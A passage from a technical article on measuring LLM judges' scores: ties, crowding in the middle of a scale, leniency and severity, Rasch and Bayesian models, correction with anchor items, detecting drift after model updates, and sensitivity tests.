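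Ties matter most when someone uses a judge to pick the best of several answers, because a tie for first place leaves the choice to chance. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. Picking the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have.

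Some of these ties may be fair, since two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions. But GPT-5 could detect many of the differences that its scores didn't reflect. Landesberg asked it to directly compare the answers in 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed. It picked a winner in 97.9% of them and agreed with the reference on 78.5%.

Some common statistics hide the problem. Kendall's τ_b, a measure of agreement between two rankings, adjusts for ties, so it penalizes a judge only lightly for producing many of them. Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. τ_b is about 0.82, although someone who picks an accepted answer at random gets the best one only half the time. In Gondara and colleagues' comparison of scoring formats, accept-or-reject verdicts had the highest τ_b for two of the three judges.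 Those verdicts left a tie for first place on 77% to 78% of the prompts, compared with 40% to 47% for scores from 0 to 100.

### Crowding in the middle

Central tendency is the testing term for a pull towards the middle of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a screening test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings, with 100 at each level except the lowest, which had 97. The set is balanced like a well-designed quality ladder, although its levels come from human scores rather than from how the items were made.

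GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that clinicians had scored 0, and a 5 to only 22% of those they had scored 5. It gave most of the others a 1 or a 4. This pattern doesn't show in the overall results, because 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the human score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet used 0 and 5 even less often. The pattern also appeared in GPT-5's scores on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

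Part of the pattern is unavoidable. Scores can't go below 0 or above 5, so any error at either end of the scale must be towards the middle. An image model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on scored clock drawings also made errors towards the middle, on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also less accurate overall, so a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale may not explain the whole gap of about eight percentage points.

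GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that clinicians had scored 4, but to only 22 that they had scored 5. Zhang and colleagues infer that GPT-5 can recognise a top drawing but withholds the top score. The same numbers would also result if GPT-5 could not tell the two levels apart, or if the clinicians had drawn the line between them inconsistently.

Text judges can avoid the top of the scale too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters gave conversations one of the two highest levels in 25.4% of their ratings. None of five automated judges did so in more than 9.3% of cases on any of the six traits they rated.

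### Familiar numbers on unfamiliar scales

The three judges in Gondara and colleagues' study gave multiples of five 74.7%, 95.9% and 99.6% of the time on the 0 to 100 scale. Favoring multiples of five makes scores somewhat less precise on an ordinary scale, and it can be more harmful when the ends of the scale are unusual numbers.

Of the thirteen scales in Kim and colleagues' main experiment, the 0.74-to-1.48 scale changed the most scores. When both sets of scores were converted to a 0-to-100 scale, 24.0% of its scores differed by more than ten points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. A separate experiment on the ends of the range produced much larger changes.

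| Range | Scores that changed by more than ten points |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 14.2% |
| 6 to 7 | 16.0% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% |

*Averages over six benchmarks, compared with a scale of 0 to 100, from Kim and colleagues. The judge was GPT-5-mini.*

On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7 to 58.5% of the answers. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, that 7 becomes 80, while a 5 on the scale of 0 to 5 becomes 100. The judge apparently kept using a familiar number instead of adjusting to the stated maximum. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused little trouble because its familiar number, 2, is almost at the top.

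This explanation fits the range from 3.7 to 4.7 less well. The most common score there was 4.6, which is not a round number, and Kim and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. Their results do show that a tester cannot convert scores from one range to another by arithmetic and assume they mean the same thing.

### Too few values

The most extreme clustering comes from a study of the Thai bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 models and three qualified examiners score the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10, in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5. Each examiner used five to eight different scores, as did Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

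Haiku explained each score with a coherent legal analysis, so someone reading only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. When it scored all 150 answers in the study, it also gave scores of 1.5 and 5.5, but only a few times.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as sorting answers into pass and fail, but the rubric suggests a more specific explanation. Under the rubric, the grader chooses one of eight described levels, each with its own range of scores, and then picks a score within that range. Haiku's four values are exactly the midpoints of four of these ranges: 1 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8. Haiku may have chosen a level and then taken the middle of its range. If so, the rubric contributed to the clustering, although it did not have the same effect on the larger models.

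High agreement between judges does not rule out clustering. In Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study, the language models agreed well on whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the five response options for that question did not work as a scale.

The thresholds in their Rasch model show why. Let x be a comment's hatefulness minus the question's difficulty and the rater's severity, and suppose the threshold is 1 for option 1 and 0 for option 2. Option 1 is then more likely than option 0 only if x is above 1, and more likely than option 2 only if x is below 0. No value of x meets both conditions, so option 1 is never the most likely response.

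The models' thresholds were out of order in this way for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and at one step for the questions on insults and status. This means only that some options were hardly ever the most likely choice, not that the raters misunderstood which option was stronger. Raters can agree closely on such a question if they all skip the same options. Human raters had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the survey's creators had already reduced it to two options.

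### Fewer categories

Sachdeva and Boudol recommend merging neighbouring options whose thresholds are out of order. This loses little information because raters hardly distinguished those options. Choosing a short scale from the start is riskier. For two of the judges in Gondara and colleagues' study, the top-scoring answer was the reference's top choice on about 51% of prompts with accept-or-reject verdicts, 57% to 58% with a scale of 1 to 5, and 61% to 62% with a scale of 0 to 100. The practical effect may be small, since Gondara and colleagues could not detect a difference between the formats when they trained models on the answers each one selected.

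Evidence on whether short scales work better is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 12 people on three scales, and found the closest agreement on the scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on the scale of 0 to 10. But the raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the scale rather than the number of categories. The results in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) favour a longer scale. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error exceeded half a point in 55% of the judge designs that used −3 to 3, and in 33% of those that used 0 to 100. The negative numbers may have caused part of that difference.

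A tester who is unsure how long a scale to use can collect scores on a longer one and merge categories after seeing which ones the judge distinguishes, because the tester can't recover distinctions that a shorter scale didn't let the judge record.

### Described levels

A prompt can also state what each score means. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction reduced the share of scores that changed by more than ten points. The share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On Arena-Hard, where quality is a matter of judgement, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

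The instruction worked by producing more top marks, which made up 95.4% of the scores on MATH-500. It therefore helps with a judge that ignores the stated maximum, but it could make clustering worse with a judge that already gives too many top marks.

The prompt in the clock study described all six levels, but the scores still showed central tendency. Zhang and colleagues then added 30 scored examples, five for each level. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. They also removed the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, and accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 fell to 5%.

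### Averages weighted by token probabilities

A judge's probabilities for each score may contain information that the printed score omits. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.1 for "6", 0.6 for "7" and 0.3 for "8", and the weighted average was 7.2. If another answer has probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same scores, both answers receive a 7 at temperature 0, but the second answer's weighted average is 6.8, which breaks the tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the weighted average over the single most probable score for this reason.

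Experiments mostly support using the weighted average. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), it was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Girrbach and colleagues also found gains for most but not all judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs, printed score | Accuracy on pairs, weighted average | Correlation with ratings, printed score | Correlation with ratings, weighted average |
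|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |

*Averages over several benchmarks, from Girrbach and colleagues. All scores are on a ten-point scale, and a random choice settles ties between printed scores.*

For the first three judges, the weighted average helped pick the better of two answers but barely changed how well the scores followed human or GPT-4 ratings of single answers, as one would expect if its main benefit is breaking ties. Qwen3 14B did much worse with the weighted average because its probabilities were a poor guide to quality. The method failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, which did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number.

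The method also has practical limits. A program has to find the token that carries the score, and a written analysis may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". Some services return only some of the probabilities. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) could get only the 20 most probable tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had to assign a tiny probability to any score not among them. Written analysis may also reduce the benefit. In the *Judgment Distribution* experiments, judges that skipped the analysis did better in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the weighted average. A likely reason is that once the analysis favors a 7, the judge puts nearly all its probability on "7".

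Scores with decimals can look more precise than they are. *IdeaReward* (2026) found that language models limited to whole numbers often gave both research ideas the same score in more than 40% to 60% of pairs, while models trained to output decimal scores produced far fewer ties. But random decimals would almost never tie either, so a low tie rate doesn't show that the scores are precise without a further test on items whose correct order is known.

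A user can shift and stretch weighted averages without changing the order of the items, so Girrbach and colleagues argue that these averages effectively solve the calibration problem. But the user still has to know how far to shift and stretch them, and the probabilities do not contain that information.

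## Inflation and deflation: scores sit too high or too low

The answers in the running example deserve an average score of 6, but the judge's scores average 7.2. Leniency is a judge's overall tendency to score high, and severity is the opposite. Both terms come from research on human examiners. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers severity and four other faults: central tendency, randomness, halo (letting an overall impression influence the scores for separate criteria) and differential severity (scoring some groups of work more harshly than others).

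### Harsher than what?

Someone who calls a judge harsh could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher than other judges | Scores from both judges for the same items | Which judge is wrong, if either |
| Harsher than human raters | Human scores for the same items | Whether the people are too lenient |
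| Harsher than the items deserve | Items with known correct scores | Whether the judge treats other items the same way |

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of the five judges gave higher average scores than a human expert, and the fifth averaged about one percentage point below the expert. The expert's average was only 36%, so a judge could inflate these scores and still give a low average.

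A high average is equally weak evidence of inflation, because the answers may simply be good.

A small average error can also hide large individual errors. In the Arabic test, Grok 4.3's scores were close to the expert's on average, but only because some were much too high and others much too low. A tester should therefore report both the average error, which shows whether scores are too high or too low overall, and the average absolute error, which shows the typical size of the errors.

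### Estimating the offset and stretch

With constructed items, a tester can fit a straight line through the judge's scores. If q is an answer's quality and s is the judge's average score for it, then:

stretch b = sum of (q − mean q)(s − mean s) / sum of (q − mean q)²

offset a = mean s − b × mean q

In the running example, the first sum is 16 and the second is 40, so the stretch is 0.4. The offset is 7.2 − 0.4 × 6, or 4.8.

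| Elements in the answer | Judge's average score | Score on the line 4.8 + 0.4q | Error on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | +2.4 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.2 | +1.2 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.8 | −1.2 |

The error on the line is 4.8 − 0.6q, which is positive below a quality of 8 and negative above it, so whether this judge looks lenient or severe depends on the answers it scores. If the tester had used only the answers with six, eight and ten elements, the average score would have been 8, which is the average those answers deserve. The judge would have appeared unbiased, even though it scored one answer 1.5 points too high and another 1.5 points too low.

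Five answers are too few to estimate the line precisely. With each answer's average treated as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the stretch runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, which is enough to show that the scores are compressed but not to measure by how much with any precision. The interval for the offset is wider, from about 3.0 to 6.6, because the offset is the predicted score for an answer with no elements, and the test included no such answer. Reporting the error at a quality the test covered, such as 1.2 points (plus or minus 0.8) at a quality of 6, is more informative.

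If the same regression is run on real work, with human marks in place of q, errors in those marks make the line look too flat. The essays with the lowest marks include some that the marker underrated, and a second marker will tend to score those higher. Likewise, some of the top essays were overrated. This effect is called regression to the mean. If only 70% of the variation in human marks comes from real differences in quality, a perfect judge will appear to have a stretch of 0.7. Constructed items avoid the problem as long as their intended quality is correct.

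### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing judges by their average scores is unfair if they scored different items. One may look severe only because it received the weakest essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, avoids this by estimating the quality of the items and the severity of the judges together. Written for any kind of item, the equation behind the hate speech study is:

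log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = item quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity − threshold k

Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. If the judge's severity is 0, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. Raising the severity to 1 lowers the log-odds to −0.5, which makes a 3 about 1.6 times as likely as a 4.

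The model can estimate how much judges differ in severity without human scores, provided that the sets of items the judges scored overlap. It also estimates the thresholds and the differences in quality between items. But the zero point is arbitrary, and the model's "quality" is only what the judges' scores have in common.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, show that language models' ratings can be reliable and still differ widely from people's. They fitted a statistical model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 small open language models, and separately to ratings of the same summaries by eight people. The language models' ratings separated the summaries more reliably than the human ones did (0.95 against 0.86), but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 between the seven largest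 models and the three human experts. A tester with only the language models' ratings would have seen the high reliability but not the disagreement with people.

Human ratings can supply the missing zero point. When Sachdeva and Boudol placed their nine hate speech raters on the human scale, all nine were less severe than the median person, which here means they were quicker to call a comment hateful. Severity also depended on the prompt. Reversing the order of the survey questions roughly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring options.

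The basic model gives each judge one severity for all items. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even the more flexible versions usually assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone and that this severity does not change over time. The judge in the running example breaks the first assumption because it is lenient with weak answers and harsh with the best one.

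### Bayesian regression for autograders

Evaluators often want to assess a judge and the chatbots it scores in the same study. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, do this with a regression on an underlying continuous scale:

underlying score = overall average + grader effect + chatbot effect

log-odds of a score of j or lower = cutpoint j − underlying score

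The cutpoints divide the continuous scale into the permitted scores. If they are unevenly spaced, a one-point increase reflects a larger change in some parts of the scale than in others.

The paper follows an invented researcher who grades 100 answers from two chatbots and has an autograder grade them too. The grader effect shows whether the autograder is harsher than she is, and the chatbot effect shows which chatbot is better. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. If the whole range for the difference between the graders is close enough to zero, she can treat the graders as equivalent in practice.

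An analyst can also add effects for individual items, or for particular pairings of grader and chatbot. The pairing effects would show whether an autograder favours its own model family. With several graders, a hierarchical version of the model estimates one average for people and another for autograders, along with how far each grader differs from its group's average. This helps when some graders have scored only a few answers.

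The regression can also explain why graders disagree. In one simulated example, the graders mostly disagreed about how generous to be, not about which answers were better. Krippendorff's alpha was initially below zero, which indicates very poor agreement, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated severity and simulated the scores again.

Without human scores, the regression can compare autograders with one another, but it cannot estimate the gap between autograders and people. It also cannot establish a bias towards long answers, because longer answers, like elaborate ones, may be better. Dubois and colleagues nevertheless interpret a preference for longer answers as independent of quality. Comparing the autograder's preference with the human's shows only whether the autograder favours length more than people do. The paper that presents the regression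 uses only simulated data, so it demonstrates a method and provides no evidence about real judges.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied the Rasch model and related methods to 12 language models and 2,377 student essays. The hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a national exam in Brazil, which awards 0 to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked every essay.

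The judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. They scored each essay three times at temperature 0.7 and returned only numbers. The whole audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
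| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

*Five of the 12 judges on the ENEM essays, in points out of 1,000, from Sunkavalli. Typical error is the root mean square difference from the human score.*

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, or about 44 points per criterion, which is more than one full step on each. Yet all 12 correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. Anyone choosing the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which had one of the largest errors.

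Sunkavalli also checked the severities against simple averages, which ranked the judges in the same order as the Rasch model. This check was possible because every judge had scored every ENEM essay.

All 11 judges still available scored below the trained markers on all four sets of English essays. The gap between the most lenient and most severe judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human markers differed by 1% or less. The extremes of 11 judges will naturally be further apart than two people, but after allowing for this, the standard deviation of the judges' severities was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

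A judge's severity on one task was a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient on the Portuguese essays, but its scores on the English ones averaged 19% of the scale below the human markers' scores. On the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the Portuguese rubric mostly preserved the order of the judges from lenient to severe (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56).

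### Compression, or noise in the human marks?

On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Strong compression and regression to the mean would each produce this pattern.

The English essays allowed a better check because each had two independent human marks. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first marker's score and measured the judges' errors against the second marker's score. The second marker is no more likely to underrate an essay that the first happened to underrate than any other essay, so the markers' errors no longer create a false slope.

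Compression remained on two of the four sets of essays, where all 11 judges showed it. It was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the ENEM figures probably exaggerate it.

The ENEM marks also come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the collection does not record who marked each essay or how many markers there were. The 189-point gap between Sonnet 4.6's scores and these marks could therefore mean that the model scored too low or that the marks were too high. This uncertainty does not affect the 219-point range, which compares the judges with each other. Errors in the marks also lower the correlations. On the English essays, the best judges' correlations with one human marker were 0.51 to 0.69, not far below the 0.62 to 0.77 between the two human markers.

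### Repeated scoring and the null results

The judges were consistent. A single score had a reliability of at least 0.80 for nine of the 12, and the other three reached that level when two scores were averaged. Temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but lowering it from 0.7 to 0 changed no judge's average score by more than nine points. Averaging repeated scores therefore makes a severe judge's scores steadier but no less severe.

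On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between the two human markers, although Sunkavalli had predicted that the best judges would be as accurate as a second trained marker.

Two other predictions failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The largest reversal in the ranking was 0.029 on the agreement statistic, but chance could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so the test could not have detected modest ones and they remain possible. The second was that model updates would change severity but not agreement with humans. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five updates.

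Halo is the effect of an overall impression on the scores for separate criteria. When judges and two people scored the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected person. The planned comparison had suggested that judges show more halo than trained markers, but it compared judges on Portuguese essays with people on English ones. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. In a separate test of six cheaper judges, scoring each criterion in its own call roughly halved the halo.

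### Correcting scores with anchor essays

A user who has human scores for some anchor items can estimate a judge's severity and subtract it. Sunkavalli tested this by drawing anchor essays at random and applying the correction to 400 others.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, average of all judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
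| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Adjust the average and the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Match each score to the human score of equal rank | 100 | 178 |

*ENEM essays, in points out of 1,000, from Sunkavalli.*

Ten anchors provided most of the benefit, and the most flexible method did worse than the simple ones because it overfitted the anchor set. No method brought the error near zero. Subtracting a constant cannot fix disagreements about individual essays, and part of the remaining error comes from the human marks.

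These remaining errors matter when a score decides whether a student passes. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against their human scores. After correction with 100 anchors, it still got 26% wrong, failing 10% that should have passed and passing 16% that should have failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted.

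Results on the English essays suggest that unreliable human marks are not the main cause of the wrong fails. With the second human marker's scores taken as correct, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays in one set, with a median of 66%. The first human marker wrongly failed 4%.

A more elaborate correction can also account for features of the answer, such as its length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the judge's underlying score as the human one multiplied by a scaling factor, plus adjustments for these features. Estimating the factor and the adjustments requires human labels. In tests with six judges, the corrected scores predicted human ratings better than the raw ones. But the method corrects scores toward human opinion, so if people also overrate long answers, that error remains.

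### When the judge changes

Severity can change when a provider updates a model, and the audit included five such changes.

| Old and new judge | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

*Positive numbers mean that the newer judge is more lenient. From Sunkavalli.*

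All five changes were larger than chance could explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen scores drop by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored anchors removed this false drop on average, leaving an error of up to 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

Detecting a change is easier than correcting it, because it requires no human scores. The user keeps a fixed set of items, has the judge score them again on a schedule, and compares the new scores with the old ones. The items have not changed, so a consistent shift must come from the judge configuration. If the differences for individual items have a standard deviation of SD, then with m items:

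standard error of the average change = SD / √m

In the audit, the standard deviation ranged from 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the standard error is therefore between about 10 and 23 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 133 points but not one of 19. In simulations, testing 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

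Checking continuously also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of testing the latest scores every time a new one arrives. On chatbot answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it by some factor. The test signals a change when the stake reaches 10, or a higher threshold if the test covers several criteria. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often the user checks. False alarms fell to 3%.

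The same anchors help a company work out why its chatbot's scores have fallen. The chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have become harsher, but only a change in the judge can affect the scores of old, fixed answers. Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchor answers and one re-scoring for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, it did so in only 7% of runs.

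Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the smaller anchor set reacted so slowly that the method attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed.

### A shift in the average is not the only change

All the judges in the essay audit ran on a hosted platform, so the hosting could partly explain the shifts in scores between versions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out for three pairs of open models by fixing the exact model files. They had each pair score research proposals, including 48 anchor proposals with various known strengths and flaws, and later tested two pairs of hosted models.

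| Old and new judge | Change on the anchors | Change on other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 harsher | 0.11 harsher, possibly none |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 harsher | 0.73 harsher |
| DeepSeek Flash to Pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not tested |

*In standard deviations of the scores in each set, from Zhang and Yang.*

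These results contradict the common belief that newer judges are always harsher. They also show that a change measured on an anchor set can differ in size from the change on ordinary work, as it did for Gemma and GPT, so anchors should resemble the items the judge will score.

Gemma's average score changed little because two opposite changes partly cancelled out. The new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. Subtracting a constant would make one end worse. Rescaling the scores as well helped little, because even the best-fitting straight line explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Mistral's average was also misleading, since the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

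Zhang and Yang therefore recommend three checks on the anchors before using a new version:

1. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. If the old and new versions rank the items less consistently than either version does when it repeats its own scoring, re-score the old items with the new judge or keep the old one.
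3. If the ranking holds but more than 10% of the items cross the cut-off, recalibrate the scores.

They chose these limits after seeing some of their data, but fixed them before testing the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. The checks indicated that both pairs needed recalibration. The two GPT versions had put 33% of the proposals in the wider set on opposite sides of the cut-off, and recalibrating with the anchors reduced this to 19%. This kind of recalibration translates old scores onto the new version's scale, which makes the two versions' scores more comparable but doesn't remove any inflation or deflation in the new judge.

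## Sensitivity: whether scores follow known differences in quality

Sensitivity is the chance that a judge gives the higher score to the better of two constructed items. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly stable, but its sensitivity is zero.

A judge should also respond only to quality. It should not prefer either of two identical items, and picking a winner anyway is a false preference. The judge that always answers 7 never shows a false preference, so a tester who checked only for those would pass it.

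*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators separated edits that only reworded a claim from edits that made it overreach. Under settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the rewordings, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that caused overreach. They changed it more often when an edit extended a claim to more cases than when it made the claim sound more certain.

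A tester should report the two figures separately. A judge that never changes its verdict gets 100% and 0%, and one that changes it after every edit gets 0% and 100%. Neither judge is useful, but both average 50%.

### Adjacent steps in the running example

The five answers in the running example form a ladder with four pairs of neighbours. Each answer has four scores, so each pair gives 16 combinations of one score from each answer.

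| Elements in the two answers | Better answer scores higher | Tie | Worse answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 and 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 0 |

The judge's sensitivity is 40/64, or 62.5%. It never puts two neighbours in the wrong order, but it misses more than a third of the differences. Sensitivity rises with the size of the gap, to 44/48, or 92%, for answers four elements apart and 100% for answers further apart. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the gap.

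Ties and reversals need separate counts. A judge that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would score the better answer higher 45% of the time and the worse answer higher just as often.

### What a tie costs

In a ranking, a tie leaves the order to chance. If a coin toss settled the 24 ties in the example, the judge would order 52 of the 64 combinations correctly on average, or 81%. Ties do more harm when a user wants the best of several answers. In Landesberg's study, at least two of the four answers to a prompt shared the top score 99% of the time.

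When a pass mark is applied, a tie between two answers does no harm if both should pass or both should fail. Suppose an answer needs eight elements to pass, and the pass mark is a score of 8. The answers with eight and ten elements can both score 8, because both should pass. But the answer with six elements also scores 8 on two of its four repeats, so it wrongly passes half the time. Raising the pass mark to 9 would fail the answer with eight elements every time and the complete answer half the time. A tester who knows the pass mark should therefore focus on pairs in which one item should just pass and the other should just fail.

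### The Chubu University study

In a study released in June 2026 and later revised and extended, Usami and colleagues tested false preferences and sensitivity on the same tasks. The main test used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels answers to each task as preferred or rejected. The judges compared each preferred answer with an exact copy of itself and with a rejected answer of similar length, and could always declare a tie.

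Two judges each compared answers under two prompts. Under the neutral prompt, a judge was to choose the better answer, or a tie if the two were about equal. Under the strict prompt, it could choose an answer only if that answer had a material advantage. The researchers required evidence that the false preference rate was below 5% and that the judge chose the preferred answer at least 75% of the time.

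| Judge | Prompt | False preferences between clones | Preferred answer chosen | Lower bound | At least 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | No |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | No |

*Lower bounds are one-sided 95% bounds. From Usami and colleagues.*

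All four combinations of judge and prompt did perfectly on the clones, so anyone relying on the clone test alone would have accepted a configuration that found the preferred answer only 59% of the time. Qwen3.6 missed the threshold under the strict prompt by half a percentage point, which leaves its usefulness unproven but does not show that it is useless. These results also depend on the benchmark's labels being correct.

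A smaller study used ladders and 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, so the answers in each pair were equally good by the checklist. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it is responding to position, but if it picks the same answer both times, it is responding to something in the text.

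| Judge | Same position both times | Same answer both times | One choice and one tie | Two ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 |

*Number of pairs out of 60, calculated from the rates in Usami and colleagues.*

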